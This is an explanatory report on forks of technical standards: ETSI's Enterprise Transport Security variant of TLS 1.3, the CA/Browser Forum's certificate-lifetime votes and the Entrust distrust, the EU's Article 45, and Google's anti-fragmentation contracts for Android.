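OpenSSL and its forks all follow the same TLS rules. In October 2018, the European standards body ETSI published a variant of the rules themselves, first called eTLS and later Enterprise Transport Security (ETS). ETS leaves out a protection that TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, had just made compulsory, but ordinary browsers can still connect to servers that use it. This makes ETS close to a real case of the plug with thin insulation that still fits every socket.

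### How two rival protocols became TLS

TLS came out of a split between Netscape and Microsoft. Netscape designed its predecessor, SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), for its own browser in the mid-1990s. Version 2 had flaws, and Microsoft responded with a revised protocol called PCT. Microsoft said PCT fixed some of SSL's shortcomings, but according to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, the rest of the industry complained that Microsoft had no interest in working with standards bodies. Netscape did not adopt PCT and wrote SSL 3.0 instead.

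Websites would have had to support both protocols or turn some customers away, so this was close to fragmentation in Simcoe and Watson's sense. The split ended when both companies agreed in talks to hand the protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that develops internet standards. The IETF made some changes to SSL 3.0 and renamed it TLS, partly to avoid seeming to rubber-stamp Netscape's work, and published TLS 1.0 in 1999.

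Microsoft's fork, PCT, did restrain the steward, Netscape, which gave up control of its protocol without any law forcing it to. But the threat was unusually strong because Microsoft could ship PCT in its own browser and server.

### Forward secrecy

Older versions of TLS allowed a method called RSA key exchange. The browser generates a secret, encrypts it with the server's long-term public key and sends it to the server, which decrypts it with the matching private key. Anyone who records the traffic and obtains that private key, even years later, can read all of it.

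The alternative, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, works like this with toy numbers:

1. Both sides know two public numbers, 23 and 5.
2. The browser picks a secret number, 7. It raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 17.
3. The server picks its own secret number, 3, does the same and sends 10.
4. The browser raises 10 to the power of 7, and the server raises 17 to the power of 3. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 14, from which they make the keys for the session.

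An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 but needs the 7 or the 3 to get 14. The numbers used in practice are far too large to guess. If both sides delete their secret numbers and pick new ones for the next session, nobody can steal them later. The server's long-term key only proves its identity. A thief who takes it can impersonate the server but can't read old traffic, which is protected by a property called forward secrecy.

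Forward secrecy was optional in TLS 1.2. In spring 2014, a Slashdot post by msm1267, *TLS 1.3 Draft Prepares to Drop Static RSA Key Exchange*, reported that the IETF's TLS group had agreed to remove RSA key exchange, which lacks forward secrecy, from the next version. *NULL Encryption and Key Exchange Without Forward Secrecy are Discouraged* (Preuß Mattsson, 2023) refers to reports that stolen keys have been used for mass surveillance. TLS 1.3 offers only methods designed for forward secrecy, apart from a mode in which both sides already share a key.

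### The banks' objection

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a trade association for large US financial firms, asked the TLS group to delay the final review of TLS 1.3. Banks encrypt traffic inside their own networks and give copies of their servers' private keys to monitoring devices, which decrypt a copy of the traffic to look for malware, fraud and stolen data. US law also requires banks to keep the messages of brokers and certain other employees in readable form. With forward secrecy, a copy of the server's private key is not enough to decrypt the traffic.

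Kennedy argued that the alternatives were worse. If the software ran on each employee's computer, employees would control the software supervising them. A busy server would have to export a huge number of session keys, because nobody knows in advance which session will matter. Devices in the middle of each connection would add delay and could fail.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) refused outright: "We're trying to build a more secure internet." Paterson added that the banks were very late, since RSA key exchange had been dropped about a dozen drafts earlier. Brown (2016), in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, asked whether weakening encryption to catch dishonest insiders would make rarer but larger insider attacks more likely. The worry is fair, because a device that holds the keys to all of a bank's traffic is an attractive target.

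According to Salz (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, the later ETSI variant also had an "only-semi-stated goal" of avoiding expensive changes to installed monitoring equipment. That avoided expense is most of s, the saving from a weaker version, in the inequality from the first section.

### Two proposals fail at the IETF

A proposal first published in November 2016 offered a way around the problem. In the 2017 version, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues), the server stops picking a new secret number for each session. In the toy example, it keeps the 3 and gives a copy to the monitoring device. The next browser picks 9 and sends 11. The device raises 11 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 20, the same secret that the browser and server share. Browsers need no changes.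 Green and colleagues acknowledged that this deliberately weakened security, and meant it only for traffic inside a company's network.

Yoav Nir (2016) pointed out that servers could already do this under TLS 1.3 as drafted, and wondered what supporters of the practice wanted beyond a document describing it. The question mattered because a firm that can weaken its own server within the existing rules has little need to fork them.

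The IETF doesn't hold formal votes and often judges opinion by asking people to hum. At a meeting in Prague in July 2017, the hum on whether to work on the problem was evenly split (Housley, 2017). Russ Housley, who co-wrote the proposal, thought more people might accept a version in which the browser or other client also had to agree. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) proposed such a version that October.

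The London meeting in March 2018 ended with "no consensus to adopt" the extension. The minutes of the IETF (2018) record objections that nobody had analysed its security and that a client could agree to share its session but couldn't know who would receive the key. Ted Lemon warned that governments might force operators to hand keys over. The IETF's security director asked whether the design could apply only to connections between servers in a data centre. The presenters said no, because some companies needed it for other clients, such as shop payment terminals.

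Lemon (2018), in *the IETF participant choice*, wrote that many opponents cared about the banks' problem, but that nobody had backed up the claim that every other solution was too expensive.

### A friendlier standards body

ETSI published eTLS seven months later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that BITS took the rejected proposal to ETSI because it was "more willing to play ball". The documents support a close connection. In both the IETF proposal and ETSI's specification, the server reuses its Diffie-Hellman key, and a central key manager sends copies to servers and monitoring devices. The two documents also use the same file format for these copies, and ETSI cites a paper by Steven Fenter, who co-wrote the proposal. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts this move, in which a sponsor chooses a more lenient certifier.

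The efforts at the IETF and ETSI overlapped for months, so the work did not simply move to ETSI after the IETF rejected it. ETSI was already working on ways for third parties to monitor encrypted traffic in July 2017, when Moriarty and Rescorla (2017), in *IETF Security Area Director Concerns with McTLS*, complained on the IETF's behalf about an earlier technique.

ETSI's *CYBER; Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) is 21 pages long and refers readers to TLS 1.3 for nearly everything. It changes two steps. The server uses a fixed Diffie-Hellman key, and its certificate carries a marker that identifies the key and describes who may hold a copy. ETSI did not need to copy the IETF's text to specify these changes, so copyright in the original specification is little protection against a fork of this kind.

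The marker makes ETS stricter than TLS 1.3 in one respect, since a TLS 1.3 server can reuse a key without notifying its clients. But ordinary browsers ignore the marker, and an optional version of ETS omits it if the firm has disclosed the monitoring to the client's operator in another way, such as through an acceptable use policy.

ETSI warned that without the variant, companies might block TLS 1.3 altogether and force users back to older, less secure versions. In its press release, ETSI (2018) described ETS as "created by industry, for industry" and argued that both ends of the connection usually belong to the same organisation. A bank could still use ordinary TLS 1.3 with its customers and switch to ETS behind its firewall.

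EFF replied that public websites might adopt the variant too, on purpose or by accident, and expose the data of billions of people. It recommended that firms record what they need on the servers, where they can remove passwords first. Green and colleagues had already argued that programmers can't predict every fault they will need to log. *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Belyavsky, 2018) quotes a more technical objection from Tony Arcieri, that a device given the shared key to read traffic could also resume sessions it had decrypted and impersonate the clients.

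### The dispute over the name

The IETF focused on the name. ETSI had written in *Reply LS to IETF Security area directors on middlebox* (2017) that it did not plan to use "TLS" except for the IETF's own standards, but noted that other standards bodies had used the term since 1994. In December 2018 the IETF (2018) reminded ETSI of this assurance and asserted its copyright and control over changes to TLS. It argued that the fixed key made eTLS "a qualitatively different protocol".

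ETSI gave way within months. Its March 2019 edition already carried the name Enterprise Transport Security. By August ETSI had also changed a key-fetching web address that the IETF had criticised, but it kept the fixed key.

On 26 February 2019, ETS received an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Most entries describe mistakes in particular products, but CVE-2019-9191 describes a design decision. Its full description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2019-9191* (2019), is that the protocol "does not provide per-session forward secrecy". It has a medium severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The entry warns buyers but can't stop anyone from using the protocol, and no patch could remove the weakness without defeating the purpose of ETS.

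### How many people use it

There is very little public evidence of adoption. The clearest example is *wolfKeyMgr*, an open source program from the TLS library maker wolfSSL that creates and distributes the shared keys. wolfSSL does not say how many users the program has. It advertises the program as having "no weakened crypto", although ETSI itself says the loss of forward secrecy is deliberate.

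ETSI has continued work on the standard with a follow-on, Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security, which adapts the idea to key exchange methods meant to resist quantum computers. But this work is little evidence that ETS is used. Known adoption is tiny, though actual adoption could be larger because ETS is meant for private networks, where outside surveys can't find it.

### NIST's alternatives

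The US standards agency NIST also took up the banks' problem. Its project was already on the agenda in Prague, where Housley's summary described it as implementing the fixed-key proposal. The final guide, by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025), came out eight years later. Housley, Fenter and employees of JPMorgan Chase and US Bank are among its authors.

An earlier draft by Souppaya, Barker and colleagues (2024), *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, describes three methods:

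- **Bounded-lifetime keys.** The server reuses a Diffie-Hellman key for a limited time and shares it with monitoring devices.
- **Exported session keys.** The server keeps using fresh keys but sends a copy of each session's keys to the monitoring system.
- **Break and inspect.** A device in the middle decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again.

Bounded-lifetime keys are essentially the mechanism that the IETF declined to standardise and ETSI adopted. NIST presents all three methods as compliant with TLS 1.3, so a bank can use bounded-lifetime keys without adopting ETS. Exporting keys preserves much more of forward secrecy, provided the bank protects the copies and eventually deletes them. ETSI and the banks had said that exporting keys would not scale, and a laboratory demonstration doesn't fully resolve that concern. *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (Schneier on Security,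 2019) quotes the US National Security Agency's warning that attackers could misuse a break-and-inspect device to issue certificates that the firm's computers trust.

The guide is voluntary, and not everyone at the IETF welcomed the project. Preuß Mattsson (2024) responded to the draft by arguing that monitoring should happen at the endpoints and reveal as little data as possible.

### What contained the variant

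Control of the TLS name had a limited effect. ETSI removed "TLS" from the variant's name, which may have made the variant harder to sell to buyers who knew only that they needed TLS. But ETSI's August 2019 specification still describes ETS as an implementation variant of TLS 1.3, and there is no sign that any firm dropped ETS because of the new name.

Refusal by browsers explains even less. It may have hurt the October 2017 proposal, which needed the client's cooperation, but ETS works without it. Browser makers might have made m large by having their products look for reused keys and refuse them, but they did not. *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) proposed such a check and expired in June 2019 without becoming a standard.

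The evidence best fits a lack of demand, though it is indirect. Banks wanted to monitor their traffic, but they didn't need a separate standard to do it. They could stay on TLS 1.2 with RSA key exchange, reuse keys quietly under TLS 1.3, or buy other monitoring products. The inequality doesn't account for firms that can get the same saving under the original standard and so have no reason to leave it. Staying on TLS 1.2 is becoming less attractive, however. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) sets out the IETF's rule that new protocols may not rely on TLS 1.2 alone. That could increase demand for ETS, but NIST's guide gives firms another way to upgrade.

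The IETF made no known concession on forward secrecy to prevent the fork, and the weaker variant stayed obscure. This was only a partial success for users, because a bank can create much the same risk without adopting ETS. If it still uses RSA key exchange inside its network, or shares a reused key with its monitoring devices, someone who steals the key can decrypt customers' recorded data.

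## Web certificates: how browser makers tightened the rules

Browser makers never moved to block Enterprise Transport Security, but they have been much more willing to tighten the rules on certificates, which websites use to prove their identity in TLS. The maximum lifetime of a certificate has become much shorter since 2017, although most of the companies that issue certificates at first voted against shortening it.

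### Who vouches for a website

Encryption does little good if the browser is connected to an impostor. So when a TLS connection begins, the server sends a certificate, a file that ties its domain name (such as example.com) to its public key. A certificate authority issues this file after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and signs it so that any change can be detected. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities chosen by its maker or the operating system's maker. The browser loads the page if the signature traces back to an authority on the list, and otherwise shows the user a warning.

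The weak point is that a certificate authority can generally certify any website, as Fotouhi Tehrani and Hiesgen (2024) explain in *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*. Even if a bank picks a careful authority, a careless one can still give a criminal a certificate in the bank's name, and the bank's customers' browsers will accept it.

The website's owner chooses the authority and mostly wants a certificate that is cheap and easy to get. Careful checks cost the authority money and largely protect people who visit other sites, so competition for customers gives authorities a reason to check less. Price matters to buyers. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), the simplest certificates, which can be free and confirm only control of the domain, had about 80% of the market. Certificates that involve a thorough check of the organisation usually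 cost a couple of hundred euros and had less than 1%.

Browser makers have a different interest, because a false certificate would deceive their own users. Each can set its own conditions for including an authority on its list. Since 2018, for example, major browsers have required authorities to record every certificate in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a false one, according to *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025).

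The shared rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which certificate authorities and browser makers vote separately. A change to its Baseline Requirements needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so just over a third of the authorities that vote can block it. But a browser maker can fork the shared rules by adding its own conditions without the Forum's permission.

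### From 39 months to 47 days

A certificate records what was true on the day of issue. If a company sells its domain the next day, it still holds a valid certificate and can impersonate the new owner until the certificate expires. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers often don't receive that information in time. Long lifetimes also delay repairs to the whole system. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) says the industry needed five years to get rid of certificates that used MD5, a broken signing method, because some were valid for that long.

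The Forum voted three times on large cuts:

| Date of vote | Proposed maximum | Authorities: yes / no / abstain | Browser makers and other users of certificates: yes / no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1 / 24 / 3 | 2 / 2 | Failed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 | Failed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, by March 2029 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | Passed |

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, was the only certificate authority to vote for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Entrust (2017), one of the authorities that voted no, reported that a main objection was the extra work for customers, many of whom bought certificates for three years at a time. Three weeks after the vote, the Forum compromised by cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 39 months to 825 days.

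Ryan Sleevi of Google tried again to shorten certificate lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). Sleevi pointed out that an authority could rely on a domain check up to 825 days old and then issue a certificate that lasted another 825 days, so a mistake could survive for about four and a half years. The browser makers voted unanimously for the cut, including Microsoft and Qihoo 360, which had both voted no in 2017, but the certificate authorities blocked it.

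Apple then acted alone, announcing at a Forum meeting in February 2020 that Safari would reject certificates issued from 1 September that year if they were valid for more than 398 days. Entrust (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting any authority that issued such a certificate. Security Boulevard (2020) reported that Google followed in June and Mozilla in July. By then Mozilla had surveyed the authorities on its list, and all of them intended to comply by September.

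They gave way because a website normally shows the same certificate to every visitor. A shop has little use for a certificate that fails on iPhones, so the strictest of the big browsers effectively sets the limit for all of them. In the inequality from the first section, m was very large. This is also a pure case of the California effect, with Apple's customers as the large, strict market. The 398-day limit later went into the Baseline Requirements, which ended the split between Apple's version and the shared one.

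After Apple's fork, certificate authorities could no longer veto stricter rules. As with Microsoft's PCT in the 1990s, the threat worked because Apple could deliver its own version directly to users. An authority that wrote laxer rules for itself would not have had this power, because it would still have needed browsers to accept its certificates.

The 2025 vote looked much less divided. Apple proposed the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), with support from Google, Mozilla and the certificate authority Sectigo. At least six of the authorities that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes, and another three abstained. The ballot also limits the reuse of domain checks to 10 days by 2029. An outdated check could then affect users for at most 57 days, compared with the four and a half years Sleevi calculated.

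It is hard to say how freely the authorities voted. Ristić writes in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* (2025) that they "had no choice" in 2020 and put up little resistance in 2025. A no vote would have achieved little if Apple could impose the limit regardless. But shorter lifetimes also threatened the authorities' income less than before. SSL.com's *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* assures customers that its annual billing stays the same, and Sectigo sells software that manages frequent renewals.

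Only the first reduction had taken effect by late 2026. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, as DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. The certificate authorities have not resisted since. In July 2026, all 19 authorities that voted supported a follow-up, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), which concerns certificates with thorough identity checks.

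The burden falls mainly on websites. With a 47-day limit, a site has to renew its certificate about eight times a year, which will hardly be practical by hand. Ristić found in 2025 that most web servers still had no built-in support for automatic renewal, and expected some companies to set up private certificate authorities for their internal systems. The Taiwanese authority TWCA gave similar reasons for abstaining, in a statement that Scott Helme reproduced on a security blog. TWCA accepted 100 days but called the step to 47 "too drastic", and feared that sites unable to automate renewal might drop encryption altogether.

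### Entrust loses its place

A browser maker can enforce its rules by removing an authority from its list. On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of public incident reports that, in Google's view, showed repeated failures to comply with the rules, broken promises to improve and no measurable progress. It does not accuse Entrust of helping anyone to impersonate a website. Google concluded that the risk of keeping Entrust on the list outweighed the benefit to Chrome's users.

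Google was careful to limit the damage to websites. Certificates that Entrust issued by 11 November 2024 continued to work until they expired, and companies could still choose to trust Entrust on their own computers. But Chrome users who visited a public site with a newer Entrust certificate would see a full-page warning. Continuing to accept the older certificates gave Entrust's customers several months to find another authority, and spared Google the complaints that would have followed if thousands of sites had suddenly stopped working.

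Mozilla and Apple dropped Entrust too. In *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World*, Nelson (2025) writes that Entrust tried to keep its customers by offering certificates issued through SSL.com. Nelson works for DigiCert, a competitor that was trying to win those customers. On 29 January 2025, seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. According to Sectigo (2025), the purchase doubled its business with large organisations. By September, Sectigo had moved more than half a million certificates to its own systems.

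*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) cites an earlier case, Google's September 2017 plan to distrust certificates from Symantec, another established authority. The threat of removal is therefore credible and gives authorities a strong reason to follow rules that their customers would never notice. Removals also leave fewer authorities to choose from, and in Entrust's case a large competitor took over its customers.

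### Why most websites stayed unencrypted

Strict rules for certificate authorities did not protect visitors to the many websites that had no certificate. The technology for encrypting web pages existed in the 1990s, and the IETF published the specification for HTTPS in 2000. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which studies this history for lessons about AI agents, reports that HTTPS was long used mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS.

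The obstacles were mostly money and effort. A site had to buy a certificate and install it, and installation was difficult even for experts. A site without one lost almost nothing, because browsers displayed its pages as usual, but its visitors risked having someone on the same network read or alter what they saw. In the inequality, s was considerable and m was close to zero.

Three changes in the 2010s altered this balance:

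- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt removed the price and most of the work. Its software asks the server to prove that it controls the domain, for instance by publishing a given value at a given address, then issues the certificate automatically and renews it in the same way.
- **Browser warnings.** Browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, so a site without HTTPS risked losing visitors.
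- **A US federal mandate.** The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, which set a floor for one group of sites.

TLS now secures virtually all web traffic, according to Dikshit and colleagues. The 2017 figures count websites rather than traffic, so the two are not directly comparable, but the change is clearly very large. It is harder to establish how much each cause contributed because the causes overlapped, and they probably also depended on each other. Browser makers would have found it much harder to justify warnings about every unencrypted site while a certificate still cost money and took an expert to install.

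Like the commercial authorities, Let's Encrypt competed on price and ease, but in this case the competition made users safer, because most websites would realistically have had no certificate otherwise. Its certificates confirm only control of the domain, not who runs the site, so they are weaker in that respect than the expensive kind.

### Article 45 and the case against browser power

A few browser makers hold the power that made certificates safer. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla cast all four browser votes in 2025, and Apple does not let Chrome use Google's list of certificate authorities on iPhones. This would amount to capture if the browser makers used their control for their own advantage, and the evidence on that is mixed. Shorter certificate lifetimes protect users, but browser makers get that benefit without paying for the renewals, so they have little reason to stop shortening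 them when the extra cost exceeds the extra safety. The 2025 ballot contains many arguments for shorter lifetimes but no estimate of how much safety the last step, from 100 days to 47, would add.

The European Union challenged this power. Its eIDAS regulation of 2014, which covers electronic identification and related services, created qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs). These name the person or organisation behind a website and come from issuers approved by national supervisors. Few sites adopted them, partly because browsers did not display the name. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed a new Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise QWACs and show the identity in a user-friendly way.

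Supporters of the article argued that people should be able to see who runs a website, and that a few mostly American companies should not decide which European authorities count. Bundesdruckerei, a German certificate provider that stood to gain from wider use of QWACs, cited consumer protection and European digital sovereignty in *Qualified website authentication certificates* (2022). Supporters also complained that nobody could appeal against a browser maker's decision, and that some browser makers issued certificates themselves and so regulated their own competitors. This last complaint is the most serious charge of capture because it involves a commercial motive.

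Browser makers replied that the law would force them to trust authorities they had not vetted and could not freely remove. Since one bad authority can endanger every website, a mistake by a single national supervisor would affect users everywhere. They also considered their own checks better. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) describes Mozilla's entry requirements as more rigorous and more transparent than the EU's, with stricter audits. In 2023 more than 500 scientists signed an open letter against the draft. Browsers had already tried displaying names for the most expensive certificates and had given it up by 2020, after studies, which some dispute, suggested that it did little for users.

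The law that the European Parliament adopted in February 2024 made concessions to both sides. It requires browsers to recognise QWACs and display the identity information in them. Article 45a, as reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), lets browsers take precautions against a certificate only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity, and they must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor in writing. But in a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission said that the article does not restrict browsers' own security policies or how they establish encrypted connections.

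ETSI's 2025 standard eased the conflict by allowing a site to use two certificates. An ordinary one, from an authority on the browser's list, handles encryption, and a separate qualified certificate (QWAC) identifies the site's owner. If a site uses a QWAC for both purposes, the issuing authority must be on both the browser's list and the EU's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* makes the ETSI standard the reference standard for browsers from 6 January 2027.

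On paper, browser makers have therefore kept control over encryption and lost some control over what they display. But Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked in its submission *eIDAS Implementing Act* (2025) that providers of QWACs should not have to join the browsers' programmes at all. Dikshit and colleagues conclude that many of the arguments on both sides still depend on how the EU and the browser makers implement the law. A hard test would come if a browser maker wanted to remove an authority that a national supervisor still approved.

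## Android: open source, compatibility tests and anti-fork contracts

Anyone may fork the published code of Android, Google's operating system for phones and tablets. But for years Google's contracts barred the largest phone makers from selling devices that ran a fork Google had not approved. Google said the ban prevented harmful fragmentation, while the European Commission thought it protected Google's search business. The ban went further than anything browser makers do to certificate authorities, since they can stop accepting an authority's certificates but don't forbid it to do business elsewhere.

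### Open code and closed apps

In 2005 Google bought the company that first developed Android. Google publishes the source code of each new version under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. By July 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide ran Android, according to a European Commission estimate cited in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026).

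The published code covers a phone's basic functions but leaves out Google's own apps, such as Maps, YouTube and the Play Store, where most users outside China get their other apps. It also leaves out a set of proprietary APIs that Google provides for other companies' apps. Apps written for these APIs don't work properly on a phone without them. The gap between the APIs and the open code widened throughout the years the Commission examined, so the open code became a less and less complete substitute for Google's Android.

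Google also controls the specification. Its Compatibility Definition Document lists what a device needs to count as Android, including a minimum screen size, a microphone and some basic security features. An automated test, the Compatibility Test Suite, checks that the device provides the functions that apps rely on. A phone maker can change the code a great deal and still pass. Samsung's phones look quite different from Google's, but they run the same apps.

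Contracts tie the specification to the apps. The UK competition authority's *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs* describes the sequence that phone makers in Britain follow:

1. A maker that wants to use the Android name commits itself to the compatibility definition.
2. It can then license Google's apps, for a fee on each device.
3. It can then earn money from Google by giving Google Search and the Chrome browser a prominent place, and more by promoting other Google apps.

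The authority examined five makers whose phones made up about 75% of the Android smartphones in use in Britain in 2024. Google paid each of them at least as much for placing Search and Chrome as it charged for the licence, plus a share of its revenue. A maker that leaves Google's version loses these payments as well as sales, which makes m larger in the inequality from the first section.

The strongest term was in the older Anti-Fragmentation Agreements. From at least January 2011, a maker that wanted the Play Store had to promise that every device it sold with Android code would meet the compatibility rules, even a device with no Google apps. Suppose a company sells 20 million phones a year with Google's apps, and a rival offers it a contract to build one million with a fork. If the company had made the promise, accepting the contract would put its licence for the other 20 million at risk,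 as well as the money it spent on the forked phones.

### Forks that needed a phone maker

Amazon has sold tablets with its own fork, Fire OS, since 2011. It sold no devices with Google's apps and had its own online shop, so the contracts could not stop it. But when Amazon looked for other companies to build Fire OS devices, six of the largest manufacturers refused, and told Amazon they were worried about clearly breaching their agreements with Google.

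Google blamed the failure of Fire OS on other causes, including the lack of the Play Store. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted that other causes were possible but noted that they were not independent of Google's policies. No contract stopped Amazon from releasing its own phone in 2014, yet it gave up on the phone about a year later, so missing apps and ordinary commercial mistakes clearly mattered too. Fire OS did much better on tablets. The UK authority's *Market outcomes* counts it among the four main operating systems on Britain's mobile devices over the past decade.

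Fire OS was closer to a contested fork than a stable one because Amazon wanted it to run Android apps, while Google put more and more of what those apps needed into closed software.

The Taiwanese company Acer planned to launch a phone in China in September 2012 that ran Aliyun, an operating system from the internet company Alibaba, but cancelled the launch at short notice. Alibaba said that Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer on Android. Google replied that Aliyun was an incompatible fork of Android and that Acer had promised not to sell one. Alibaba denied that Aliyun was a version of Android. Few phones in China used Google's apps, so the threat could work only because Acer sold Android phones elsewhere.

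### Forks beyond Google's reach

Google's app store does not operate in mainland China, where phone makers sell Android devices with their own stores and services. Chinese makers that also sold phones with Google's apps abroad still had to follow the compatibility rules at home, even though their Chinese versions of Android are often called forks. These versions are therefore evidence that Android can reach users without Google's apps, but not that incompatible forks can.

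Huawei is a better test because it lost Google's apps against its will. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying it. Huawei could still use the open code, but its new phones could not carry the Play Store, and its sales outside China fell sharply. In China, where buyers had never had the Play Store, it kept a large business. Huawei put its own system, HarmonyOS, on phones in 2021. The early versions could run Android apps, but the version released in October 2024 could not and no longer contained Android code. Huawei had a large home market and its own app store, and the trade ban left it no alternative. Few other companies that might fork Android are in that position.

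GrapheneOS is a fork of Android designed for stricter security. A non-profit project develops it, mainly for Google's Pixel phones, which let users install another operating system and can still check it for tampering. GrapheneOS makes memory errors harder to exploit and lets users deny an app access to the network. Users can install the Play Store as an ordinary app, without the special privileges it normally has.

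GrapheneOS mostly reaches people willing to install an operating system themselves. Google does not certify it, and some banking apps won't run on it because they use a Google service to check for certified phones. That check is meant to catch phones that someone has tampered with, but it also works against a stricter version of Android. In March 2026 Motorola announced a partnership with the project to support GrapheneOS on future phones. Support from a large manufacturer would make it much easier for the fork to reach ordinary buyers.

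### The European and Korean cases

FairSearch, a group of technology companies, complained to the European Commission about Google in March 2013. In July 2018 the Commission decided that Google had abused its dominant position and fined it €4.34 billion. The ban on forks was one of four sets of contract terms at issue. Two others required phone makers to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store. Under the last, Google paid manufacturers and mobile networks not to install rival search services.

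The Commission accepted that Google could require compatibility on phones that carried Google's apps. It objected to the ban only for extending that requirement to phones without them.

Google offered four main justifications, and the General Court rejected all of them in September 2022:

- **Compatibility.** Google said that it had to prevent Android from breaking up into incompatible platforms. The court replied that Google could protect compatibility among phones with its apps without keeping other phones off the market. It also pointed to Android's market power, which made it hard to believe that a few forks threatened its survival.
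- **Reputation.** Buyers might blame Google for a bad fork. The court found that Google could have forbidden forks to use the names "Google" and "Android", which would have restricted competition less.
- **Free-riding.** Rivals would profit from Google's work. The court considered this a consequence of Google's own choice to publish the code.
- **Benefits to set against the harm.** Google wanted the advantages of compatibility weighed against any loss of competition. The court saw no need, because those advantages did not depend on excluding incompatible forks.

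The reputation argument resembles the dispute over Enterprise Transport Security, where ETSI gave up the TLS name but kept its weaker variant. When a standard's owner controls the name, buyers can tell that they are getting something different. App developers might still have to support another version, which was part of Google's concern.

The General Court annulled the part of the decision about one type of payment and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026). It also upheld the finding that the anti-fragmentation agreements could limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and strengthen Google's dominance.

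Reactions to the final ruling were divided in much the same way as the original dispute. In *European Commission Issues Problematic Antitrust Decision Against Android* (2018), the technology industry association CCIA had described the agreements as a way to keep Android stable. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, welcomed the final ruling. Google replied that Android offers choice, as Horne reported in *Google loses final fight over $4.7 billion Android antitrust fine* (2026). The phone makers Gigaset and HMD had supported Google in the case, according to PPC Land (2026). Their support is some evidence in Google's favour because the terms bound companies like them, but both also depended on Google's licences.

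South Korea's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in September 2021 and fined Google about 207 billion won (roughly $177 million). One of its examples was Samsung's 2013 smartwatch, which had used a modified version of Android until Google objected. The Seoul High Court upheld the decision in January 2024.

Google had already relaxed the ban in Europe in October 2018. Manufacturers could sell incompatible phones there alongside certified ones, but they had to pay for Google's apps. No large manufacturer seems to have made much use of this freedom. Other obstacles remained, since forks still lacked the Play Store and Google still paid manufacturers to promote its apps. Seven years of restrictions may also have left few forks to adopt.

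The General Court did not decide whether fragmentation was harmful, because it considered a ban that covered phones without Google's apps excessive either way. The safety part of Google's defence therefore has to be judged on other evidence.

### Compatible phones without security fixes

The contracts kept phones compatible but not secure. In 2015 CIO reported that a University of Cambridge study had found 87% of Android devices vulnerable to attack. When the study scored manufacturers on security, only Google's own Nexus phones got more than 5 out of 10. The ban on forks had been in force for at least four years by then.

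The compatibility tests mainly checked whether apps worked. A phone could pass them when it went on sale and then go months without a security fix, and its owner wouldn't notice, just as someone using a plug wouldn't notice that its insulation was too thin. A manufacturer could save money by not preparing fixes and still remain compatible and keep access to the Play Store.

Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, compared four manufacturers using about 367,000 official update records for 599 devices, from 2014 to 2023. One of the researchers worked at Google. They measured the delay from the date of Google's monthly security bulletin, which lists newly fixed flaws, to the release of an update that included the fixes:

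| Manufacturer | Devices | Average updates per device | Average support period | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 275 | 16.5 | 757 days | 140 days |
| Oppo | 72 | 8 | 583 days | 35 days |
| Xiaomi | 223 | 3 | 170 days | 32 days |
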